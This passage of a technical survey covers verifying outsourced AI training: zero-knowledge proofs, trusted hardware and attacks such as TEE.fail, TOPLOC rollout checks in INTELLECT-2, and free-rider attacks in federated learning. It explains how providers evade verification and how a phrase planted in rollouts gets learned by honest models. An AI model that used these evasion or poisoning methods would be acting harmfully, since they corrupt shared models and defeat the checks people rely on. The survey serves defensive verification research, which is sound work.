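None of these systems comes near the scale of pre-training a leading model. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a design that would. It is meant to let governments check a company's claims, such as that a training run stayed below a legal limit on computation, without showing the auditor the company's data, weights or architecture.

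1. Before training, the company publishes a hash of its private training specification and Merkle roots of the data and the starting weights. It then proves one complete step on examples that the auditor picks.
2. During training, the GPUs compute Merkle roots for six sets of intermediate values in each layer at every step. A device on the cables between machines separately hashes the traffic.
3. Once the company can no longer change these records, the auditor reveals a random seed that selects steps, layers and individual numbers to check.
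4. The company reruns the selected computations from stored weights and uses a zkVM to prove that the chosen numbers are correct and match the earlier hashes.

The device on the cables matters because the company supplies every other record. Without the device, the company could commit to a consistent history of a computation that never happened.

Unlike the earlier systems, this one would check the floating-point arithmetic the GPUs performed. It splits each number into its sign, exponent and digits, then uses whole-number arithmetic to check that the rounding rules were followed. This takes an estimated 90 constraints for each multiplication and addition. For Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights, checking every matrix product in one training step would take about 5.5 × 10¹⁸ constraints. At the speed the researchers assume for 1,024 GPUs, this would take about 170 years.

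One proposal is to check 4,605 random entries of each matrix product, and fewer for attention. This reduces the time and cost of a step to about seven hours and $14,000. If 1% of the entries in a product are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is about 10⁻²⁰. If only 0.01% are wrong, the check misses all of them 63% of the time.

One proposal for a training run of 100,000 steps that costs $100 million is to check 10,000 single operations, several hundred larger ones and ten complete steps, for about $326,000 in total. Training itself would cost 2–10% more, mainly because the GPUs must produce reproducible results. The company training the model would also need 81 terabytes of storage to keep the weights from the last 100 steps.

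Of these costs, the best supported is the slowdown from reproducible arithmetic. The researchers measured 1.6% to 8.2% on a 7-billion-weight model with eight H100 GPUs, and the slowdown grew with the length of the input. They have not built the proof system, and its costs are calculations from assumed speeds. Several assumptions look favourable:

- The estimate counts 2,048 tokens per step, whereas Llama 3.1's batches held millions. Each entry of a weight gradient is a sum over the whole batch, so proving a real step would take much more work unless the auditor also samples parts of the batch.
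- The 90 constraints assume standard rounding after each addition. Tensor cores don't round that way, as Badash and colleagues found, so the proof would have to imitate each chip.
- The measured slowdown leaves out tensor parallelism, in which several GPUs share each layer. The reproducible settings available for that traffic lost 64–89% of its bandwidth, though a custom program might avoid the loss.

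Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a usable proof of concept in about 36 months and list 13 open problems. They think the riskiest is proving the gradient calculation in real floating-point arithmetic, which nobody has done for a complete language model. Their first target is a model with only a million weights. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning, training runs spread over several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their weights.

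Others doubt that such proofs will be practical soon. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an overhead of about 500,000 times from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes rerunning sampled work in a sealed facility instead, with zero-knowledge proofs as a "plan B" for when they mature.

The disagreement is narrower than the 2026 proposal's title suggests. By the proposal's own figures, proving a complete large run is infeasible, and only sampling makes the approach practical. It offers a random audit in which the auditor never sees the model. Like other random audits, it can miss a brief deviation. If data were swapped in 100 of 100,000 steps, the auditor would have to check the inputs of about 3,000 steps to have a 95% chance of detecting it. Those checks should take little compute, but the proposal's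 suggested mix of checks doesn't include that many.

### Trusted execution

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected part of a processor that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The processor encrypts the memory the protected program uses. It also holds a secret signing key, which the manufacturer vouches for with a certificate. The client checks what is running by a procedure called attestation:

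1. The client sends a fresh random number, so that the provider can't reuse an old answer.
2. The processor hashes the software it loaded into the protected area and signs that hash together with the random number.
3. The client checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hash with that of the training program it ordered.
4. If they match, the client sends its data through an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area.

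Training also needs a GPU. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs since the H100 each have a signing key and a confidential mode. The protected program on the main processor requests a signed statement of the GPU's firmware and settings, checks it, and then exchanges only encrypted data with the GPU. When training ends, the program can sign a hash of the final weights, which links the model to the attested code.

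The signature establishes which software started, but the client has to check that this software would do the training correctly. The attestation is valid even if the training program has a bug or accepts whatever data the provider supplies, so the program has to check the data against the client's hash and refuse changes to the settings. The GPU's attestation does not list the calculations it performed, so the client relies on the attested program to send the GPU the right ones. In a run on many machines, every machine must pass attestation and the program must protect the connections between them.

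In confidential mode, a GPU computes at close to normal speed. Most of the slowdown comes from encrypting data as it enters and leaves the GPU, so a single GPU working on a small data set slows down little. GPUs that exchange gradients at every step can slow down much more, depending on whether the hardware encrypts that traffic at full speed.

A provider can also train outside the trusted hardware and use that hardware only for checks. Xia and colleagues describe a fine-tuning system that commits to the values passing between blocks of layers, then reruns randomly chosen blocks in trusted hardware. The system lengthened training by 11–36% and, for a model with 14 billion weights, stored 179–304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples. The checks run on the provider's GPU instead of the verifier's, but like other sampling methods, they can miss cheating in the blocks they skip.

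The main doubt about TEEs is whether their signing keys stay secret. Side-channel attacks recover secrets from traces such as timing or memory access patterns, and manufacturers have repeatedly had to issue fixes. In autumn 2025, academic teams published three physical attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that use a device placed between a server's processor and its memory. TEE.fail worked on current memory and recovered the keys that Intel processors use for attestation. An attacker with such a key can sign a false statement that protected software is running. The TEE.fail paper showed that this also undermines the guarantees of Nvidia's confidential mode.

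Intel and AMD do not intend their protection to stop attacks of this kind. That is reasonable for a bank renting servers in a guarded data centre, but much less reassuring for a client who hires a stranger, because the stranger owns the machine and can open it. An attacker could also use one leaked key to produce many false attestations until the manufacturer revokes it.

Better enclosures might help. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposed "guarantee processor" that would sit beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof case, record the training, and destroy its secrets if anyone broke in. The processor's proponents recommend open-source designs so outsiders can inspect the logic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that custom verification chips would take six to ten years to reach data centres, but they promote a competing method, which may bias their estimate.

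### Whom the client has to trust

Trusted hardware requires the client to trust that the chip manufacturer designed the protection well and kept its keys safe. The client must also assume that the provider lacks the skill or the motive to attack its own machine. This assumption is safer for a large cloud company, which has a reputation to lose and controls who enters its buildings, than for an anonymous provider, which lacks both safeguards. A deposit would deter an anonymous provider only if somebody could later detect the forgery.

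With a complete cryptographic proof, the client no longer has to trust the hardware manufacturer or the provider. It still relies on well-studied mathematical assumptions and on software that few researchers have examined. Xia and colleagues tested a version of zkLLM, a proof system for language models, and found that the code did not tie the weights to the claim, so changing the weights alone still gave a valid proof. Liao and colleagues found a related gap in proofs for reward models, which score other models' answers. A generic proof stayed valid after they swapped details such as which request or model it belonged to. Both faults lay in what the software proved, and the client could not have detected them from the proof itself.

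The sampled proofs for very large runs add another party, because somebody has to run the device on the network cables. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues prefer a device that the auditor owns and installs. Their interim version uses the company's existing network cards with signed firmware, so the auditor would again have to trust a manufacturer's keys.

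## Checking rollouts in distributed reinforcement learning: INTELLECT-2

A client can use strangers' computers for reinforcement learning without letting them calculate any weights. During training, a language model writes answers to problems, a program scores them, and the optimizer makes high-scoring answers more likely. Each answer, including the reasoning that leads up to it, is called a rollout. Generating rollouts usually takes far more computation than learning from them, so the client can outsource that work and update the weights itself.

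*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Prime Intellect used distributed reinforcement learning to train a language model with 32 billion weights. For two weeks, volunteers contributed GPUs over the internet. Their machines downloaded recent weights, generated answers (rollouts) to mathematics and coding problems, and ran the code in those answers. Prime Intellect's machines updated the weights, sent them out through relay servers and checked the submissions. Rollouts took about 4.5 times as much computation as the updates, so the volunteers' machines did roughly 80% of the computation.

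In each round, the providers wrote 16 answers to each of 256 problems. A method called GRPO turns the scores in each group of 16 into advantages:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and four of the 16 answers are correct. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The trainer makes every token in an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

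A provider that wants to save work can generate its answers with a smaller model, run the correct model at lower numerical precision, use older weights to avoid the 62-gigabyte download, or submit text it already has. A provider that wants to influence the model being trained can choose which answers to submit or plant content in them.

### How TOPLOC checks an answer

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes the main check in INTELLECT-2. The check compares activations, the intermediate values a model calculates for each token. The last layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produces 4,096 activations per token, which the model uses to calculate the probability of each possible next token.

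1. While writing, the provider collects the last layer's activations for each block of 32 tokens.
2. It picks the 128 largest, packs their positions and values into a short code, and submits the code with the text.
3. The verifier runs the finished text through its own copy of the model and picks the 128 largest activations in each block.
4. It looks up those positions in the provider's code and compares the values. Honest GPUs differ slightly, so it accepts the block if enough of the values have the same exponent and the mean and median differences in the remaining digits are small.

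The code is a polynomial that passes through all 128 points. For a smaller example, suppose the two largest activations are 7 at position 2 and 13 at position 5. The line y = 3 + 2x passes through both points, so the provider needs to send only the numbers 3 and 2. A verifier that evaluates the line at positions 2 and 5 gets 7 and 13, while other positions give meaningless values. A polynomial through 128 points has 128 coefficients of two bytes each, and the whole code takes 258 bytes per block, or about 8 bytes per token. The block's full activations would take about 262,000 bytes.

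Checking an answer is much faster than writing it, although both take about the same number of multiplications. A model writes one token at a time, and the GPU has to read all the weights from memory for each one. For a model with 8 billion 16-bit weights, that is 16 gigabytes per token. An A100 reads about 2 terabytes per second, so it needs at least 16 seconds to write 2,000 tokens. The verifier already has the whole text, so it can process all the tokens together, which would take about a tenth of a second at the GPU's top speed.

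Verification's speed advantage over generation shrinks when a provider generates many answers at once, because each reading of the weights is then shared among all of them. Jaghouar and colleagues describe verification as up to 100 times faster than generation, whereas Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, put the usual throughput gain at three to five times. Ong and colleagues report a validation time of 81 milliseconds. In INTELLECT-2's run with shorter answers, verification typically finished within a minute, partly because the verifier checked only a random subset of the submissions. Making the codes slowed providers by about 1%.

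### What TOPLOC detects

Ong and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 10 billion weights (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, INTELLECT-1-Instruct and Gemma-2-9b-it) on A100 and RTX 4090 GPUs. TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision that they tried, and rejected no honest answers. They warned that the margin for detecting 8-bit arithmetic was small and that a slightly fine-tuned model would be hard to tell from the original. They did not test compression of the KV cache, which stores values for earlier tokens.

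Karvonen and colleagues report that TOPLOC, with its single threshold for all models, fails to detect minor changes such as quantization, which stores weights in fewer bits. The threshold seems to be the problem, because when they fitted one to each case, they could detect 4-bit weights from TOPLOC's codes after a few tokens. Their own activation code, which uses random projections, matched TOPLOC's accuracy with 25–75% less data.

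Even with a better threshold, the codes would show only that the right model processed the text, not that it wrote the text. A provider can generate an answer with a small model, or take one from a file, and then run it through the large model once to make valid codes. This takes little time, for the same reason that verification is fast.

### The full list of checks

INTELLECT-2 therefore adds other checks. Jaghouar and colleagues list them in this order:

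1. **Activations.** The TOPLOC codes must match.
2. **Ending.** The answer must reach the maximum length or end with a stop token to which the model gives a probability above 10%. This prevents providers from cutting answers short.
3. **Token probabilities.** The verifier looks at the probability the large model gives to each token. These cluster near 1 if the large model wrote the text, while text from a smaller model produces a second cluster near 0.
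4. **Problems.** The provider must have answered the problems assigned to it.
5. **Scores.** The reported scores and advantages must lie within set limits.
6. **Format.** The training software must be able to read the file.

If a submission fails, Prime Intellect penalizes the provider and removes it from the run.

Some of these checks are weak. A few planted words in a long answer would hardly change the distribution of token probabilities. The limits on scores don't catch a provider that reports a wrong answer as correct, because a score of 1 is within the limits. Jaghouar and colleagues don't describe recalculating the scores. The rule about endings can also reject honest work. In *Gumbel Substitution*, Fanucci and El Hassani (2026) found honest answers whose stop token had a probability below one in a million.

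### Choosing which answers to submit

A provider could distort the training by answering only easy problems. To prevent this, INTELLECT-2 assigns problems using a seed that the verifier can recalculate:

seed = provider's address × step + number of submissions in this step

Within a step, a provider gains nothing by skipping a hard problem, because its submission count doesn't change until it submits something. A provider with several addresses could still choose among several sets of problems.

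The seed determines which problems a provider works on, but not which answers it submits. A provider can generate 100 answers to a problem and submit the 16 it prefers. All 16 will have valid activations and normal token probabilities, because the right model generated them.

In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) showed how harmful this can be. They trained four small models that shared their answers, and an attacker controlled one of them. The attacker queried the model 80 times per question and submitted the longest answer that earned the highest score. The honest models' answers more than doubled in length. Neither of their proposed defences, a check on token probabilities and a second model acting as a judge, stopped this attack. INTELLECT-2 penalized answers that missed a target length, which might have limited the attack.

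Another attack planted a phrase in otherwise correct answers. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so the honest models learned the phrase along with the solution. After about 40 rounds, their answers almost always included it. The two defences worked much better against planted text.

### Cheating on a live network

Templar Research's *grail-v0* reports cheating by real providers. Its system, grail, runs on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants, and trained a model with 1.5 billion weights. Providers' pay rose with the number of valid rollouts they submitted. The verifier compared 4-byte activation codes at 16 positions in each answer it checked.

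The codes failed to catch two kinds of cheating. Some providers wrote answers with a smaller model and used the correct model only to make the codes. Others changed the first few tokens of an answer so that they gave away the solution. The model then had little left to work out, and its answers became much shorter.

Templar Research responded with a check on token probabilities, over the whole answer and over its opening. The check mainly uses their 10th percentile, which drops when an answer contains many unlikely tokens. Answers from honest providers sometimes fail, so the verifier bans a provider for about two hours only if a significant share of its answers fail. It bans a provider immediately for a wrong activation code. The trainer uses new rollouts while the verifier is still checking them, so a previously trusted provider can affect about six minutes of training before the verifier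 catches it.

*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) states that grail's codes keep out rollouts from outdated models and puts their strength at about 148 bits. Templar Research derived that figure from the odds of guessing all 16 codes at random, but a provider with slightly outdated weights does not have to guess, because its activations will be close to the right ones.

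### Outdated weights

Some delay in delivering new weights is unavoidable in distributed runs. INTELLECT-2 took about 14 minutes to send them out, so providers worked with weights from two or more steps earlier. In a test on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, delays of up to four steps did not hurt learning. The relay servers kept only the last five versions of the weights, and the system typically rejected rollouts from older versions.

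The verifier may not notice if a provider uses a slightly older version of the model than it claims, since one step of reinforcement learning changes the model very little. Fanucci and El Hassani measured how often a given version picks the same token as the current one when both use the same random numbers. The rate was 99.1% with current weights, 99.0% one version back and 95.7% four versions back. This similarity also limits the harm from using slightly old weights.

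### Fixing the random choices

Shared random numbers also let the verifier check who wrote the text. A model gives each possible next token a score. A common way to choose a token is to add a random number to each score and take the highest total. Suppose "yes" scores 2.0 and "no" scores 1.5, and the random numbers are 0.3 and 1.1. The totals are 2.3 and 2.6, so the model writes "no". A verifier with the same random numbers will also get "no", even if its scores differ slightly.

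Karvonen and colleagues found that honest providers and verifiers agreed on more than 98% of tokens. Their check detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly within 300 tokens, without extra data from the provider. Detecting a compressed KV cache took about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

Prime Intellect added a check of this kind to TOPLOC for a data-generation project in July 2025. Its *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) reports that 1,253 GPUs produced 4 million answers and that the system wrongly penalized providers 37 times. The median check used one twenty-fifth of the resources needed to repeat the work. The company did not say how many cheats it caught, so these figures don't show how well the system detects cheating. It trained its next reinforcement-learning model on a single cluster of 512 GPUs (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, *INTELLECT-3*, 2025), so it didn't need to check strangers' work.

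Fanucci and El Hassani used shared random numbers in a run on Reliquary, another Bittensor network, in October and November 2026. Providers using a total of 161 accounts supplied 15.75 billion tokens, which the trainer used to update a 9-billion-weight model over 158 steps. The random numbers depend on the problem, the model version, the answer's place in its group and the token's position, so a provider can't write 100 answers and keep the best 16. It can only abandon a whole group and lose the pay. The coordinator also scores the answers itself.

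To count towards training, an answer must match the verifier's choices on at least 90% of the tokens where the model was not nearly certain. Reliquary accepts answers from models up to 16 versions old but pays only for matching tokens, so a provider with outdated weights earns less. Where the tokens differ, the trainer uses the token its own model would have picked as the training target. Any planted words remain in the model's context, but the model is not trained to repeat them.

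The 90% limit excludes 4-bit weights, which matched about 85.5% of the time, but allows 8-bit weights, which matched 96–97%. Without the limit, a provider with an RTX 3090 could have earned 59% more by switching to 4-bit weights. Early in the run, the checks stopped a provider whose match rate fell as low as 58% on some answers. Fanucci and El Hassani could not tell whether the provider was cheating or its software was broken. They acknowledge that a provider can compute all the random numbers for an answer in advance and might choose early words to influence later ones.

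INTELLECT-2 and Reliquary need a verifier that the client trusts. *VeriLLM* (2025) proposes letting any participant audit a model's answers. The audit uses Merkle trees, random sampling and comparisons of activations, and adds about 1% more computation.

### Why this does not work for gradients

TOPLOC can tolerate numerical drift because drift has little chance to build up. The verifier uses the provider's exact tokens, so a rounding difference at one token cannot make the two calculations continue with different text. In training, rounding differences carry over from one step to the next, and Gensyn argues that they would grow large enough to make TOPLOC's method fail. This objection is strong against comparing the results of a long run, but weaker against replaying short intervals from saved checkpoints, as OVIG does.

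The verifier also loses its speed advantage. A training step already processes all the tokens in a batch together, so a verifier that repeats the step does as much work as the provider. INTELLECT-2 avoids both problems by calculating every gradient on trusted machines, so the client needs enough hardware of its own for roughly a fifth of the run's computation.

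## Free-riders in federated learning: stale and fabricated updates

Federated learning can't keep gradient calculations on trusted machines, as INTELLECT-2 did, because only the participants may see the data. A server sends the current model to every participant. Each participant trains it on private data, such as a hospital's patient records, and returns the changed weights. The server averages these weights, usually giving more influence to participants with more data, and sends out the result for the next round.

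The server normally doesn't have a participant's data, so it can't replay the training. A free-rider can therefore return weights without training and still receive the improved model every round. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) separates free-riders who lack data or computing power from selfish ones who have both. A selfish free-rider is harder to catch because it can do a little real training when that helps it pass a check.

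### What a free-rider can send

Lin, Du and Liu first described these attacks in *Free-riders in Federated Learning* (2019), and Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi analysed their effect on the model in *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2020). Let θ_t be the model the server sends out in round t, and u the change a participant claims its training made.

| Method | Claimed change |
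|---|---|
| Return the model unchanged | u = 0 |
| Send random numbers | each entry of u drawn evenly from −R to R |
| Resend the last global change | u = θ_t − θ_{t−1} |
| Resend it with noise | u = θ_t − θ_{t−1} + noise |
| Imitate the noise of training | u = σ·t^(−γ)·ε, where ε is standard random noise |

The server can immediately detect a free-rider that returns the global model unchanged. A free-rider can instead submit random numbers, but these must fall within a plausible range R, which an experienced free-rider can guess. Resending the last change to the global model is a better fake because that change is the average of everyone's updates from the previous round. Two free-riders who both do this submit identical updates, but they can hide the match by adding noise.

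In the last method, σ sets the size of the noise and γ sets how quickly it fades. Fraboni and colleagues estimated σ from the change in the global model over the first round, so the free-rider needs no data.

### The effect on the shared model

Suppose ten participants have equal influence and three of them return the model unchanged. If the seven honest updates average h, the server's average is

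(7h + 3·0)/10 = 0.7h

Each round's step is 70% of its proper size, and all ten participants receive the resulting model.

The missing 30% slows training but doesn't necessarily change the final model. Suppose honest training halves the remaining distance to the best model in each round. With three free-riders among ten nodes, each round leaves 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 65% of the distance instead of 50%. Reducing the distance to 1% of its starting value then takes 11 rounds instead of 7. With nine free-riders, it would take 90.

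If the three resend the last global change instead, they do even less damage. With a constant honest update h, the steps would be 0.7h, 0.91h, 0.973h, approaching h. The stale updates only make the model slower to change direction.

Fraboni and colleagues proved a general version of this result. The averaged model still converges, in expectation, to the one the honest participants would have produced alone, even with free-riders present. The variance around that model grows with the share of the data that the free-riders claim to have, and any noise they add increases it further. If both the training noise and the free-riders' noise fade to zero, so does the extra variance. The proof assumes that each participant's loss is quadratic around its minimum, which is only an approximation for a neural network.

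The experiments fit the theory. They used five honest participants and enough free-riders to account for about 15%, 50% or 90% of the declared data. When models were trained to predict the next character in Shakespeare's works, final accuracy stayed within the range of 30 runs without free-riders, even at 90%. Training slowed only slightly at 50%, but at 90% the loss did not converge in a reasonable number of rounds. Falling accuracy is therefore unlikely to reveal a few free-riders. They mostly harm the other participants, who do extra work for a model that everyone receives.

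### Looking for unusual updates

Most defences compare the updates within a round and flag the outliers. Lin and colleagues tried an autoencoder, a network that compresses each update and then reconstructs it. They expected it to reconstruct fake updates poorly, but in one test with 100 participants, it reconstructed the free-rider's random numbers more accurately than any honest update, probably because the random numbers had such a narrow range.

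STD-DAGMM detects free-riders from features of each update, including how widely its values spread and how common its compressed form is. In tests on handwritten digits, it identified one free-rider among 100 participants, even when the free-rider sent back the last change to the global model with well-chosen noise added. With 20 such free-riders, no threshold separated them from the honest participants.

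Detection was easier when only a random share of participants joined each round. A free-rider then received the global model less often, so the difference between the last two copies it received covered several rounds and was conspicuously large.

In *FRIDA*, Recasens, Horváth and colleagues (2024) tested STD-DAGMM on colour photographs with 100 participants. They measured detection with the F1 score, which combines the share of free-riders caught with the share of accusations that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1. STD-DAGMM scored 0.29 to 0.71 with ten free-riders, depending on the attack, and at most 0.05 with 40.

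Comparing directions has a different weakness, which Sendros, Pavlidis and colleagues (2026), in *Tokenized Reward Systems for Federated Learning*, found in a scheme that pays participants. The server scores each update by the cosine of its angle to the average update, so 1 means the same direction. But the average includes the update being scored. For pure noise, the score comes out at roughly

length of the update / (K × length of the average)

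where K is the number of participants in the round. Noise keeps the same length throughout training, while the average shrinks as the model converges. With ten participants and noise of length 2.1, the score reaches 0.5 once the average has shrunk to 0.42.

In one run, the honest participants' mean score fell from 0.72 in the first five rounds to 0.28 in the last five, while the noise senders' rose from 0.06 to 0.49. When rewards were proportional to score, the noise senders received 10.3% of them on average, although they made up a sixth of the participants. In a private version, participants proved only that their score was at least 0.5, and everyone who passed was paid equally. The noise senders received 24.5% of the rewards in that run, and only they passed in its last four rounds. Sendros and colleagues suggest leaving each participant's own update out of the average, which would remove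 the bias it introduces but complicate the private proof.

### Looking for signs of real training

Recasens and colleagues look for evidence that a participant trained at all. In one approach, the server sends all participants 100 test examples, called canaries, each round and requires them to train on these along with their own data. It then checks whether the returned model has an unusually high loss on the canaries, or whether the update points in the direction that training on them would produce.

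Another approach uses each update to estimate how common each label is in the participant's data. An honest participant's estimates should vary from round to round about as much as everyone else's. They should also differ from a simple blend of the overall label distribution and a uniform one, because copied updates and noise tend to produce such a blend.

The table gives F1 scores for one free-rider among eight participants. The free-rider scaled its fakes to resemble honest updates.

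| Check | CIFAR-10, similar data | CIFAR-10, very uneven data | CIFAR-100, similar data | CIFAR-100, very uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of update | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Spread of values | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Loss on canaries | 0.94 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| Direction on canaries | 0.86 | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.11 |
| Labels steady over time | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.66 |
| Labels unlike a blend | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

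Every check did much worse on CIFAR-10 when the data was uneven, meaning that some participants held mostly a few kinds of image, as a specialist clinic might. A check that always caught the free-rider but scored only 0.56 would also flag one or two of the seven honest participants in a typical round. Most of these checks flag anyone more than one standard deviation from the average. If honest scores followed a bell curve, that rule would flag about a third of the participants in a round with no free-riders.

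The blend check did best on uneven data. When honest participants added noise to protect their privacy, it still scored 0.88 or more against two kinds of fake, but only 0.16 to 0.39 against the third, which was the last global change with noise added. The canary checks scored no more than 0.25 against any of the three. A selfish free-rider can also train on the canaries alone, which got past the direction check but not the loss check.

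### Free-riders who start out honest

A participant can also train honestly for a few rounds and then stop. *Rethinking the Defense Against Free-rider Attack* (2022) introduced a detector, WEF-Defense, that counts how often each weight in one layer changes by more than the average during local training. It adds these counts over the rounds, so early honest work can hide later cheating. In *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns*, Nakamura (2026) had 30% of the participants stop after two honest rounds. On handwritten digits, WEF-Defense scored an F1 of only about 0.2 against those who sent back the last change to the global model as their own update.

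Participants report their own counts of weight changes, so a free-rider has to forge these too. Nakamura designed a forgery that splits the last change to the global model into small steps, adds noise to each, and counts the weight changes as if they came from training. He also built a defence, S2-WEF, in which the server uses past global models to compute the counts such a free-rider would report, then looks for participants with similar counts. The server also looks for counts unlike everyone else's, and it evaluates each round separately.

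With one free-rider among ten participants, S2-WEF reached a mean F1 of at least 0.90 in 39 of 40 combinations of data and attack. The exception, a combination with uneven data, reached 0.86. In one of its five runs, an honest participant's counts happened to resemble a copier's.

S2-WEF made the most false accusations when nobody was cheating, flagging 8.8% of honest participants per round on a set of census records and 9.7% on CIFAR-10. With one free-rider present, it flagged only about 1% and 0.4% respectively, judging by the precision Nakamura reports. This is probably because one of its thresholds always lies just below the most unusual score in the round, so somebody exceeds it even if everyone is honest. Leaving out the flagged updates hardly affected the model, whose accuracy on CIFAR-10 went from 90.3% to 90.1%. The harm would be much greater if a flagged participant also lost its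 pay or its access to the model.

### Measuring each participant's contribution

The server could instead test whether an update improves the model on held-out examples:

contribution = (loss without the participant's update) − (loss with it)

A positive value means that the update helped. This catches random numbers and training on irrelevant data, but a resent global change usually still points downhill and can earn a good score. The server also needs suitable examples, which private data may make hard to obtain. A hospital with rare cases could get a low score simply because the held-out set contains few of them. (Open language-model runs that score updates this way have public text to test on.)

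The Shapley value is a fairer measure that averages a participant's contribution over every possible group of the others. Ten participants form 1,024 groups, and 30 form about a billion, so exact calculation soon becomes impractical. *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* (2026) estimates contributions from the updates alone. Its tests with five participants measured whether the method could detect one that had copied a very small amount of data many times to look normal. Detection was weaker early in training, when the method flagged some honest participants.

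Reducing a low contributor's influence on the average does little to deter a free-rider, who only wants the model. S2-WEF has the same weakness, because it excludes flagged updates but still sends everyone the same model. *Rethinking the Defense Against Free-rider Attack* proposes giving suspected free-riders a separate model without the honest participants' contributions. This removes the reward for cheating, but a free-rider caught late already has a nearly finished copy. It also makes false accusations more harmful, because an honest participant with little or unusual data may need the shared model most.

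Organizations that use federated learning mostly rely on contracts to protect themselves against free-riders. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, interviewed 21 people involved in joint projects between organizations such as hospitals and banks. All of them described established relationships governed by contracts, which set the training procedure and the penalties for breaking it. Some worried that members with little data would gain the most, and one remedy was to require similar amounts from everyone. A contract lets the other members seek compensation from a free-rider, but only if someone detects the cheating.

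### Replaying training without seeing the data

Secure aggregation, a common privacy measure, reveals only the sum of the updates to the server, so the server cannot check individual ones. Some private alternatives prove that a hidden update stays within a size limit, but an update of zero also meets that limit.

*OPFL* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) makes replay possible through secure multi-party computation. Several computers each receive a random-looking share of a participant's data and update, and together they repeat the training step without any of them seeing either. As in OVIG, participants put up deposits and face random audits with a measured tolerance, but in OPFL they also commit to their private data before training starts.

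In tests on three models, participants reused old gradients for up to nine steps between honest ones. The replay caught every reused gradient and rejected no honest ones, but this result depended on calibrating the tolerance on enough steps. When the tolerance was based on only 20 steps, up to 32.4% of one language model's honest updates failed on inputs longer than those used in calibration, and none failed when it was based on 100.

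Private replay is slow even for a small image network with 61,700 weights. Replaying all 5,000 gradients in a job would take about 1,920 seconds, or 0.4 seconds for each single-image gradient. Auditing 1% of them would take about 20 seconds, excluding setup and communication. At that rate, a participant who skipped 100 of 1,000 rounds would face a 63% chance of detection, and Su and colleagues calculate a deposit of 1.76 times the value of the saved work. Auditing 5% raises the chance to over 99% and lowers the deposit to 1.12 times that value. These deposits cover only the saved computation, not the value of the model that a free-rider might lose or keep.

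OPFL checks the computation but not whether the data are worth learning from. A free-rider with a GPU and no data could commit to invented examples, train on them faithfully and pass. The check rules out the fakes that take the least computation, but it doesn't protect a project whose members joined mainly for one another's data.

### Late in good faith

An honest participant with a slow machine can also send a stale update. In the usual form of federated learning, as Kuo and colleagues describe it, the server waits for every update before it starts the next round, so a slow participant delays everyone. Asynchronous versions don't wait, so a slow participant may return an update computed from a model several rounds old.

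A late update from an honest participant, unlike a resent one, contains new information from the participant's data, but the two may look alike to the server. The late participant started from an older model, so its update partly repeats progress the others have already made and may resemble the recent global change. S2-WEF treats that resemblance as suspicious. The experiments by Lin, Nakamura, Sendros, Su and their colleagues included stale updates only as a form of cheating, so they don't show how often these checks would exclude slow but honest participants.

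Replay could distinguish an honest late update from a resent gradient if each update came with the version number of the model it started from. OPFL replays an audited step from the current model, so an honest late update would probably fail and cost the participant its deposit. If the audit started from the declared version instead, replaying the committed data should reproduce an honest late update, but not a resent gradient that its sender claimed to have computed from new data. The server could then limit how old an update may be, as INTELLECT-2 did for rollouts, or give late updates less weight without treating their senders as cheats.

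## Scoring strangers' updates in an open pre-training run: Covenant-72B

Scoring an update by how much it lowers the loss is more practical when the training data is public. Covenant AI, which grew out of Templar and also develops grail, used this method to pre-train a language model with 72.7 billion weights over the internet. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the run, which anyone with suitable hardware could join without approval. Earlier internet runs of this kind, such as Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, accepted only approved participants.

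The run began in September 2025 and covered about 1.1 trillion tokens in 6,190 rounds. At least 70 different providers took part, and each needed about eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. On average, 24.4 providers submitted updates per round, and the run used 16.9 of those updates. It could use at most 20 per round.

### What a provider sends

Exchanging gradients after every training step would be far too slow over home or office connections. In each round, every provider instead starts from the same weights and trains alone for 30 steps, which takes 20 minutes. It then sends a pseudo-gradient, which is the total change over those steps:

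pseudo-gradient = weights at the start − weights after 30 steps

If a weight goes from 0.50 to 0.47, its entry in the pseudo-gradient is 0.03. Every provider subtracts the average of the selected pseudo-gradients from the starting weights, so they all begin the next round with the same model.

The provider compresses its pseudo-gradient before sending it. It divides the numbers into blocks of 4,096 and keeps only the 64 largest in each block, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This reduces each block from 131,072 bits to 896, which is the 146-fold compression that Lidin and colleagues report. The whole pseudo-gradient shrinks from about 291 gigabytes to 2. The provider stores what it left out and adds most of it to the next round's pseudo-gradient. Communication took about 70 seconds per round.

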